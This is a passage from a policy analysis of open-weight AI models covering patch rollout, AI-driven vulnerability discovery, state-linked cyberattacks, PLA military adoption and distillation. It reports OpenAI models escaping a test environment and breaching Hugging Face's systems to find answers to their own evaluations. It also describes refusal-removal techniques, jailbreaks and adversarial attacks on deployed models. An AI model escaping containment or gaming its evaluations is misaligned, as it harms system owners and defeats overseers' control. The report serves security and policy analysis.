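Han and Takahashi then tried to repair each family with a single patch. In the basic version of the method, they run the parent model on harmful and harmless prompts, average its activations *h* for each group, and subtract:

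*v* = mean(*h* on harmful prompts) − mean(*h* on harmless prompts).

Han and Takahashi take a direction in the model's internal activity associated with harmful requests and turn it into a patch, a small change to the weights that strengthens safe behaviour. Anyone can attach the patch to a derivative without further training. In the Llama family it recovered about 55 percent of the average loss across safety, hacking misuse, needless refusals and general ability, and safety ended up better than the parent model's. In a family based on Alibaba's Qwen it recovered about 36 percent, with a sharper trade-off between safety and usefulness. Han and Takahashi do not claim that the patch would stop someone trying to defeat it. They also warn that publishing such directions risks misuse, since others have used the same technique to remove refusals.

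An example with invented numbers shows how much derivatives can slow a repair. Suppose an open model often writes code with a particular security hole, and people are running 40,000 copies of the original and 60,000 copies of derivatives. The developer publishes corrected weights. The makers of the most popular derivatives, which account for half of the 60,000 copies, repeat their fine-tuning on the new weights. The other makers no longer update their models. Of the users who are offered a repaired version, 70 percent install it. That repairs 49,000 copies and leaves 51,000 with the fault.

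| Copies (illustrative) | In use | Repaired version available | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40,000 | Yes | 28,000 |
| Derivatives whose makers rebuild them | 30,000 | Yes | 21,000 |
| Other derivatives | 30,000 | No | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 49,000 |

In general, if *a* is the share of copies that are the original, *r* the share of derivative copies whose makers rebuild them, and *u* the share of users who update when they can, the repaired share is

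*u*[*a* + (1 − *a*)*r*] = 0.7 × [0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5] = 0.49.

Even if every user updated at the first opportunity, the share would reach only 70 percent. By comparison, estimates by Durumeric and colleagues imply that operators fixed roughly 87 to 95 percent of the vulnerable encrypted sites within two months of Heartbleed. The example also assumes that the corrected weights remove the fault.

In this example, users have a reason to update because the insecure code hurts them. Zingg and colleagues observe that this incentive disappears when the fault lets a user harm others. Someone who wants a jailbroken model to help with a weapon will keep the old version, and the potential victims cannot protect themselves by updating. Even if the repaired share for such faults reached 99 percent, the danger from a determined attacker would hardly change.

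### Repairs to closed models

A closed developer can repair a model without users having to install anything, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. But the fault had also reached users through an update on OpenAI's servers. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting called the Columbia Convening, lists protection from unexpected model updates as an advantage of openness. A company that runs its own copy of a model keeps the existing faults, but the developer cannot add new ones by changing the model remotely.

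GPT-4o was also an easy case because OpenAI could go back to an earlier version. If every version has the fault, a closed developer faces the same uncertain retraining as an open one, but it can put a filter in front of the model in the meantime.

Outsiders have trouble checking such a repair. They can repeat the prompts that used to cause the failure, but if the failure is gone, they cannot tell whether the developer retrained the model, added a filter or corrected only the responses to those prompts. Zingg and colleagues add that a provider may serve a different model from the one it advertised, or change it later. With open weights, a tester can run the old and new versions side by side and fine-tune the new one to see whether the fault comes back.

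### Outside findings that changed a model

Few repairs are well documented. The clearest case is GPT-4o, a closed model whose faults outsiders found without having the weights. For leading open-weight models, there is little public evidence of the full sequence in which an outsider reports a fault, the developer publishes retrained weights, and independent tests confirm that the fault is gone.

The GLM models come closest to a test. Z.ai issued its release statement for GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, about five weeks after CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai co-wrote, the company cited dual-use risks and had vetted security partners evaluate the new model before it published the weights. CAISI had not found evidence of this much caution with GLM-5.2, but nothing shows that its findings prompted these steps. Anthropic later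 tested GLM-5.3 and got past its safeguards more often than not. Because Anthropic and CAISI used different tests, comparing their results doesn't show whether the safeguards had improved, but the safeguards were clearly still weak. Five weeks may have been too short for Z.ai to act on CAISI's July findings.

Outside research has more visibly influenced how developers test their models. Outside researchers had been publishing attacks that fine-tune models for harmful purposes since 2023. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it in this way to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

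Zingg and colleagues say that much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of language models comes from work on open-weight models that they then applied to closed ones. Much of this benefit of open release goes to users of closed models, because a closed developer that learns of an attack this way can add a defence for all its customers at once. People running the open model on which researchers discovered the attack remain exposed until they install a fix or move to a newer model.

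## Whether capable open models help defenders or attackers more

Faults in AI models are hard to repair, but programmers can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software once they know about it. Capable models have become good at finding such flaws, so people with open models could make all kinds of software safer. This is the strongest security argument that the signatories of the July letter have. Attackers can use the same models to find the same flaws, so whether open models help defenders more depends largely on whether defenders can repair flaws before someone exploits them.

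### When publication favours defence

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing research that people could misuse prevents more harm than it causes. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model whose full weights OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of the delay borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers generally publish the flaws they find after warning the software's maker.

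A publication gives attackers little if they could have got the knowledge anyway or cannot use it. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that the attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. They add that published weights are especially useful to people who cannot afford to train a model. Defenders' gains depend on the same two conditions, and also on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how much it costs to spread.

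Disclosing software flaws tends to help defenders more than attackers. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret achieves little. Disclosure is much less helpful to defenders in other fields. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge would help a country build a bomb without helping anyone build a shelter.

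Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively judge that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. This is mainly because they expect people to use AI to exploit social habits, which can't be patched like software. They cite criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. It would be very disruptive for people to stop relying on voices to recognise each other.

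This reason applies less to a model that attacks software, where patches do exist. But publishing a capable model also differs from publishing a single flaw, which gives a program's maker one thing to fix. A model can find thousands of flaws across many programs, and the argument for openness in software assumes that the people responsible for those programs can fix them fast enough to keep up.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common defence that some other group will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is in tension with judging a release by its marginal risk, because a developer whose rivals have already published similar models can say that its own release adds almost no risk.

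### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of an open model helping a defender comes from Hugging Face, which hosts most open models. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system. A malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines, and over a weekend the agents collected passwords and other credentials and spread to several internal clusters. The company's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the attack.

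Hugging Face then had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading models through commercial APIs. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead. Staff used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

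Hugging Face mentions using GLM-5.2 only to analyze the attack afterwards, though *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) also credits the model with detecting it. The company did not know at first which model had attacked it, but OpenAI announced a few days later that the attack came from two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) reports that they had escaped a test environment and were looking for the answers to their own evaluations. Because the attack came from closed models and Hugging Face used an open one to analyze it, a ban on open weights would have hurt only the defender.

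This is one incident, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. Still, the company drew a modest lesson, recommending that defenders have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an attack. It also said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A closed developer could have prevented the refusals by approving Hugging Face as a trusted customer in advance. The logs would still have gone to an outside company, though, and a closed developer could not have avoided that as easily.

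### Thousands of findings, far fewer fixes

Finding flaws before anyone exploits them could protect everyone who uses the software, while investigating a break-in helps one victim. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it also launched a public ledger of security flaws. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the total as 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), some were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Z.ai credits the findings to its GLM models in general, so GLM-5.3 may not have found all of them.

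By 18 August, four days after the launch, Z.ai had disclosed 53 of the flaws and was keeping the other 2,383 under embargo, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. It rated 1,097 of the total critical or high in severity. Embargoes are normal practice because they give maintainers time to write a patch before attackers learn the details. But these figures don't include how many flaws the maintainers have confirmed or fixed. Until those counts are available, the ledger is evidence that Z.ai's models can produce many bug reports, but not that the reports have made software safer.

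Other programmes do publish counts of fixes, and the counts are sobering. Anthropic has been using Claude models, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, to search open-source software for flaws. Outside security firms help check the findings before Anthropic sends them to maintainers. Few of these flaws had patches in May 2026, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, and Anthropic (2026) gives the count for November. Trail of Bits, a security company, keeps a similar running total for its own AI-assisted project.

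| Programme | Flaws reported | Known fixes | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Anthropic, 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Trail of Bits, running total | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
| Z.ai, 18 August 2026 | 2,436 found, 53 disclosed | No count | Unknown |

The shares are not strictly comparable. Trail of Bits counts every report it filed, including those it closed on closer inspection, and has proposed another 213 fixes that maintainers have not yet accepted. Anthropic counts only the patches it knows about. Anthropic's share doubled in five months, but models are finding flaws faster than maintainers are fixing them, and the number of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

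A project with enough staff can keep up with the bugs AI finds, but few open-source projects have a security team like that of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after gaining access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. AI bug reports had previously taken Mozilla's engineers more time than they were worth. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the improvement to more capable models and better techniques for steering them and filtering out false alarms.

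Most of this work did not need open weights. Mozilla and Anthropic used a closed model, and Z.ai had compiled its ledger before it published GLM-5.3's weights. A developer can search the world's software with a model that nobody else has, then send out the results. Open weights make the search cheaper and let anyone carry it out. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* compared how well models find a common flaw that lets one user open another user's records. GLM-5.3 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 and cost 15 cents for each real flaw, compared with $1.04. At that price, a small company or a criminal could find a thousand flaws for $150.

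The backlog is riskier once the weights are public, because an embargo works only while outsiders cannot find the same flaws. If Z.ai's models found 2,383 flaws that are still undisclosed, someone else running GLM-5.3 on the same code will probably find some of them too, and an attacker may need only one.

### Attacking the gap between a fix and an update

Even a finished fix can help attackers. Open-source projects write their code in public, so a fix is usually visible before the next version of the program reaches users. Security researchers call this delay the patch gap. During it, anyone who compares the old code with the new can see roughly where the flaw is. In the past, few attackers could use the gap, because turning a fix into a working attack took considerable time and expertise.

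The research group Epoch AI tested whether the open model GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox using only the information that was public when each version came out (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six versions Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and computing cost about $1,000 per version. No provider refused or blocked any of the requests, which the researchers presented as a security exercise.

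The $1,000 excludes preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early experiments and building a realistic test environment, or at least $16,700 for each version attacked. An attacker would need to repeat some of that spending but probably not all of it. Epoch spent a similar amount on Google's Chrome browser and never broke in. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so later attacks of this kind should be harder. The researchers make no claim about whether open models favour attackers overall.

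A closed model can do this as well. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working attacks from 8 of them. It did the same with 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. The important difference is that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it restricted access to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues describe this as a head start, during which the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. GLM-5.3 ended the head start after about five months.

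Defenders can respond by shortening the gap. Suppose a project releases an update every *R* days, fixes appear in its public code at random times in between, every fix ships in the next release, and users install it at once. An attacker needs *e* days to turn a fix into an attack. If *e* is less than *R*, the average time for which a fix leaves users exposed is

(*R* − *e*)² / 2*R*.

With a release every four weeks and an attacker who needs two days, users are exposed for an average of 12 days per fix. Weekly releases cut the average to 1.8 days. If the attacker needs only 12 hours, the average with weekly releases is 3 days, and the project would have to release daily to cut that to 3 hours. An attacker who needs two weeks gains nothing from a weekly schedule, which is why slow, scarce human experts were a smaller threat.

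Firefox and Chrome have moved to weekly updates, but Ament and colleagues doubt this is fast enough. They suggest keeping fixes out of the public code until those fixes are ready to ship. That would help, but supporters of openness may find it odd that open-source projects would become less open as a defense against attacks that use open-weight models.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

In late September and early October 2026, hackers broke into South Korean banks and other financial companies. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that the attacks hit at least seven companies and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people. About 25,000 of them were Shinhan Bank customers, whose names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits were exposed.

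The evidence about which models the attacker used comes from *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), by the American security firm CrowdStrike. ARTEX is a Chinese-made tool in which AI agents probe a network for weaknesses. According to Lee's summary of the findings in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026), ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, and the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker motivated by money, possibly working alone. It found what might be personal details in a request for help with a CV, but they included two different ages and CrowdStrike could not confirm them.

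CrowdStrike's account is plausible and detailed, but the claim that DeepSeek's model did most of the work in the breaches rests on one company's investigation. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee call the breaches an early warning, but they rely on public reports for DeepSeek's role. Lee's summary does not specify whether the attacker ran the weights privately or paid for a hosted service, which could in principle have closed the account. It is also unclear how well the banks would have resisted a less well-equipped attacker. The chairman of South Korea's financial regulator admitted that the official response to AI-assisted attacks had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas".

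If one person did carry out the breaches, they fit Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone well, because they could operate an attack tool but could hardly have trained the model inside it. A better-organised group has used the same tool. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a China-linked group that combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. The group targeted more than 200 organisations and, CrowdStrike says, broke deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that no government or victim had confirmed this.

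These cases show that attackers like cheap models that comply with their requests, but it is harder to show that they needed open weights, because a closed model with weak refusals might have worked as well. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, comes closer to showing that need. It describes a hacker who used DeepSeek to break into systems automatically, while Western AI services refused to help with attacks. The safeguards on hosted models apparently worked, and the hacker went elsewhere. In The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026), the South Korean security firm Genians reports that a North Korean group runs language models offline. No provider can monitor or ban users who do that, and they can do it only because someone published or leaked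 the weights.

Many attackers are still not very good at using open models. Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint told Axios in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2, but that much of the AI-written malware researchers had found was poor. Baker said attackers wanted to use the models on a large scale but did not yet have the skill. The South Korean breaches came about three months later, so this lack of skill may not last.

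### Biology and fraud

Defenders of software at least have a remedy that they can copy to millions of machines at almost no cost. Amodei's example of a pandemic virus is so different because biology has no equivalent. Someone has to design a vaccine, test it on people, manufacture it and give it to billions. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and that HIV still has no vaccine. Publishing how to make such a virus helps attackers without giving defenders much they can use.

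Amodei's estimate that defence would take years even in the best case may be a little pessimistic. British and American regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. But people in many countries waited much longer for a dose, and millions died in the meantime. Software fixes are expected much sooner, and a browser maker that took eleven months to ship one would be considered negligent.

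The comparison does not entirely favour attackers. An attacker can run a working software attack as soon as the model has written it, but someone with instructions for a virus still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Shevlane and Dafoe raise this issue when they ask whether a publication is sufficient for an attack. The biological risk therefore depends heavily on how much a model helps with the laboratory work, and refusals are weak evidence of that. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks, but its answers may still have been useless. Biological attacks are probably harder to carry out than cyberattacks and far harder to recover from, so even a small increase in their likelihood could outweigh a large improvement in software security.

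Fraud falls in between. A bank can add checks before it transfers money, but it can't stop customers from trusting a familiar voice. Automatic detection of AI-made text and speech is of limited help. Grover is a model built to write fake news for research. When its developers filtered its articles through their own detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect. Checking telephone calls for cloned voices might also mean monitoring everybody's calls.

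A developer that publishes a general-purpose model publishes its abilities in all these fields at once. The benefit to software security cannot justify the biological risk unless the developer can separate the two. Filtering biology out of the training data might separate them, and it has given lasting protection in some experiments. If it works on the largest models, a developer could release a strong programming model that knows little about biological viruses.

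### Defenders without access to closed models

Supporters of open weights reply that caution also harms people. Closed developers restrict access to the models that are best at hacking and grant it mostly to large organisations. SecureWorld's *Alert* puts the number of organisations in Project Glasswing at roughly 200, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Forlini that attackers respect no guardrails and that open source is the fastest way to give everyone else the same capabilities, "not just the biggest companies".

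Defenders can also lose access to a closed model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models, three days after one of them went on general sale. Defenders who had built their work around those models had to find alternatives. No government can switch off a copy of GLM-5.2 that is already on a hospital's server. Sherman argues that banning Chinese models from the United States, as some have proposed, would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had refused to help.

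This is a good argument for giving defenders better access, but publishing the weights is only one way to do that. David Sacks took the Hugging Face case as a reason to loosen the restrictions on American models, open or closed. Developers can also approve defenders individually, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work. Registration suits companies that plan ahead, but it is less useful to a company that discovers a break-in on a Saturday night, or to a volunteer abroad who maintains a small but widely used program.

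Access to a model would not be enough for that volunteer anyway. The hundreds of projects on Anthropic's list received their bug reports without running a model, and most of the reported flaws still have no known fix. Many maintainers need help writing and testing patches more than they need another way to find flaws. Z.ai seems to recognise part of this. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that the company will audit selected projects itself and give defenders access to its models through its "Open Source Shield" initiative.

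The case for open weights is stronger where organisations cannot send data outside their own networks. South Korean rules keep banks' internal networks separate from the internet, which limits their use of outside AI services for defence. After the breaches, the regulator said that the only way to stop attacks that use AI was to defend with AI. It added that the government was considering easing the separation rules. A bank could use AI for defence without any easing of the rules if it ran an open-weight model inside its own network.

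## What a rival state gains from published weights

An army, like a bank, can run an open-weight model inside its own network, where nobody outside sees the questions or the answers. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has been asking suppliers for models it can use this way since at least October 2024. A rival state can also adapt published weights to military tasks, study how the model is built, and use it to train a better one. Building a better model takes much more than running the published one, which requires little besides the weights.

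| Use of the weights | Chips | Data | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model on a secret network | One or a few servers | Only the documents the model will work on | Engineers who can install and maintain it |
| Adapting it to military tasks | The same, or somewhat more for days or weeks | Military examples, which are scarce and often secret | Fine-tuning specialists, and officers who can judge the answers |
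| Learning from its design | Thousands, to build a large model with the lessons | A full training set | Researchers who could design a model themselves |
| Training a better model | Thousands or more | Material beyond what the open model can supply | A leading AI laboratory |

### Running a model on a secret network

Hosted models are poorly suited to secret work. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, wanted AI to help with sensitive military source code but considered other companies' models unsuitable for classified material, according to a July 2026 Reuters investigation carried by MyJoyOnline. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. An army that can download a good enough model does not need to train one this way.

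The PLA's purchase notices show which AI models it wants to run. Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes several notices that two House committees cited in their November report. In October 2024 the PLA wanted Z.ai's GLM models on an office network, where staff could adapt them. In January 2026 it sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support development with both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. A request for comments in May listed DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models, and required all four to work without internet access. In July the PLA wanted DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and assist with clinical decisions. Some of this is work that any large organisation might give to AI, but Recorded Future (2025) found PLA-affiliated writers arguing that generative AI could also improve intelligence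 analysis and commanders' decisions.

A rival state can run published weights on modest hardware. McFaul and Bresnick, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), have analysed thousands of PLA procurement documents about AI. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, they describe a PLA laboratory that asked in May 2025 for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to use with two models, DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so it fits on two of these chips. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would need at least twenty, plus some memory for the computation itself. An army that wanted to run thousands of copies at once would need far more chips, but one intelligence office would need only a few servers.

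DeepSeek's best-known model of the requested size is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that DeepSeek trained further on answers from R1. If the laboratory meant that model, it was asking for an American open-weight model with additional Chinese training.

### Adapting a model to military work

ChatBIT is the clearest case of Chinese military researchers using American weights. In a June 2024 paper, six researchers from three institutions, two of which were under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described fine-tuning Llama 2 13B, a fairly small Meta model, to gather and process intelligence and answer military questions. Reuters reported on the paper that November in a story that Dawn ran as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). The researchers wrote that ChatBIT did better than some models about 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured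 this. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions, and did not say whether it had entered service.

Meta replied that any PLA use of its models was unauthorised. Its terms prohibited military use and espionage, but it could do little to enforce them against people who had downloaded the weights. Meta also said a single, outdated model was "irrelevant" when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, pointed out that the researchers had used only 100,000 military dialogue records, "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models.

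Pineau's comparison is a little unfair, since training a model from nothing takes trillions of tokens and fine-tuning normally uses far less. Fine-tuning on 100,000 records could plausibly train a model to answer in the style of a staff officer, but it would probably add little about warfare that was not already in the model. Data may be the harder problem for the PLA here, because China has not fought a major war since 1979 and has few recent records of its own forces in combat, which an open model cannot supply.

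Besides ChatBIT, Reuters found a paper by two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned aircraft maker, who used Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics from the air. Another paper described using Llama to process data for the police. Sunny Cheung, who studies Chinese technology at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, called ChatBIT the first substantial evidence that PLA experts were systematically trying to exploit open models. The papers are good evidence of attempts to use these models, but they do little to show that China's forces became any stronger.

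DeepSeek released R1 less than three months after the Reuters story, and the PLA soon had strong Chinese models to choose from. A later Reuters investigation, carried by BusinessWorld in October 2025, found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen.

### Papers, tenders and working systems

Most of what outsiders know about these projects comes from research papers, patents and purchase notices. A paper is evidence that someone tried an idea, and a patent is evidence that someone wants to own it. A purchase notice is stronger evidence of military demand because a unit has at least planned to spend money, but the supplier may never deliver. None of these documents proves that soldiers are using the system.

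| Date | Project | Kind of evidence | In military service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | ChatBIT, built on Llama 2 | Research paper | Not known |
| February 2025 | Norinco P60 vehicle, running DeepSeek | Public unveiling by the manufacturer | Not known |
| March 2025 | Cyber training range linked to DeepSeek | Purchase notice | Not known |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek system for comparing battle plans | Researchers' summary of their own results | Not known |
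| 2025 | DeepSeek for drone swarms that target small aircraft | Patent filing | Not known |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek for translation, flight-path analysis and comparing images | Purchase notice | Not known |

The P60 comes closest to a working system. Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, presented it as a vehicle that can carry out combat-support operations by itself at 50 kilometres per hour, but press statements are poor evidence of how well it works or what DeepSeek's model contributes. The planning system is even harder to assess. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University wrote that it had evaluated 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, where human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and the system's usefulness also depends on whether its evaluations are correct.

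The PLA's interest in hacking deserves more attention because tests have already shown that open models are good at it. In March 2025, a military unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range, a network where staff can practise attacks, that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House committees quote the same two phrases from a notice of 10 July, so the PLA may have repeated the request or wanted a second range. Practice on a range could prepare staff for real operations, but the committees did not identify any in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

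McFaul and Bresnick also found requests to use DeepSeek in systems that control groups of unmanned vehicles and in systems for propaganda and "psychological attack." They read the documents as a sign that the PLA is experimenting widely, but acknowledge that public notices cannot support comprehensive claims about what it has adopted. This reading seems about right, since secret projects may never appear in public tenders and the documents could understate the PLA's use of AI as easily as overstate it.

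The committees' most serious allegation concerns Zhipu, which makes the GLM models and trades abroad as Z.ai. They reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They understand the bureau's work to include intercepting communications, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. American intelligence agencies generally use that phrase for a conclusion that is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated well enough for high confidence. The public report does not describe what the visitors discussed, and outsiders cannot assess the classified annex that the House Homeland Security Committee lists.

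If the channel exists, Zhipu's decision to publish weights matters less to the PLA. A military unit that deals directly with the developer could ask for early versions, models without trained refusals, or help from the engineers. Publication would still save time, since any PLA unit or contractor can download the weights without arranging a deal. But the PLA would probably get China's best models whether or not their developers published them.

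Published weights give a country without a leading AI laboratory an ability it would otherwise have to buy, steal or do without. North Korea, for example, could hardly train a model like GLM-5.3, and its hackers already run language models offline.

### Learning from the design

The published files reveal a model's architecture, meaning how many layers it has, how large they are and how they connect. This can save a rival some experiments. DeepSeek's engineers wrote in January 2024 that the detailed design of their large language model largely followed Llama's. The strongest open models are now Chinese, so American developers can study Chinese designs in the same way.

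In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who leads CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, lists what she calls algorithmic secrets: a model's architecture, the sequence of training steps, practical know-how and new research ideas. The weights do not directly disclose the other three besides architecture, though some developers describe parts of them in papers. Toner adds that such a secret may fit in a single sentence, and that researchers often carry secrets in their heads when they change employers. A closed developer can therefore lose much of its knowledge even if its weights never leave its servers.

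Studying a model can also help a rival attack anyone who uses it. Meta changed its policy in November 2024 to let US government agencies use Llama, according to RSIS (2025), a Singapore research school. If an American agency uses a published model to sort intelligence reports, a foreign intelligence service can download the same model and use its gradients to search for wording that makes the model misread a report. The agency would not see this preparation. If the agency fine-tuned its own copy, the attack would be less reliable but might still work.

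### Training a better model

A rival can keep training an open model, which saves it the cost of starting from scratch. It can also distil the open model by training its own model to imitate it, which works better with the weights than without them.

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Let *p*(*w*) be the probability that the teacher gives to token *w*, and *q*(*w*) the student's. With the weights, a developer can read every *p*(*w*) and train the student to reduce

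−Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*),

added up over the whole vocabulary. This is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. A hosted service usually returns only the token it picked, *w*\*, so the developer has to reduce −log *q*(*w*\*). Suppose the teacher gives "infection" a probability of 60 percent and "inflammation" 30 percent. With the weights, the student can learn both numbers from one example. From the text alone, it would take many answers to the same question to estimate them. On average the two methods push the student in the same direction, but the second needs more examples. The first works most easily when both models split text into the same tokens.

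Holding the weights also removes the practical obstacles. The developer pays only for computing and can ask as many questions as its chips allow.

But Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, told Reuters that models trained to copy a teacher model's answers remain less capable than the teacher and gain only selected abilities. A rival gains most when the open model is well ahead of its own. The House committees found that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative to Chinese models at the price and performance customers want, so American open models currently offer China little. The gain would be far larger if a leading American laboratory published the weights of its best model.

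### Copying a closed model through its answers

Keeping the weights private prevents most of this, but not distillation, because the developer still sells the model's answers.

Someone who wants to copy a model's programming skill, for example, first writes a large and varied set of programming problems. They send the problems to the model through ordinary accounts and save the answers, along with any reasoning the service displays. They discard the bad answers, which is fairly easy with code because they can run it. Then they train their own model on the rest, test it, and write more problems of the kind it still gets wrong.

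Toner points out that distillation is not inherently improper. Google distils its large Gemini models into the smaller, cheaper Flash versions, and academics distil companies' models for research. The American companies object to competitors doing it, which their terms of service forbid. Toner also stresses that distillation cannot steal a whole model. It mostly produces training data, which lets a developer shorten or skip some stages of its work. If an average answer is 1,000 tokens long, 16 million answers amount to 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of a training set of 15 trillion. The developer still needs the other data, the staff and the chips. But the distilled portion can be much more useful than its size suggests, because it consists of worked solutions to hard problems.

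Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that institutions linked to the military widely use distillation. At the North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry, researchers used Claude 3 Haiku to write examples for training a model that classifies social media posts. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model to fit on drones, where it could support navigation and targeting without a radio link. Reuters does not say the drone model was distilled from an American one, and shrinking one's own model is ordinary engineering, so not all of the documents can be counted as cases of copying from American companies.

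### The accusations of 2026

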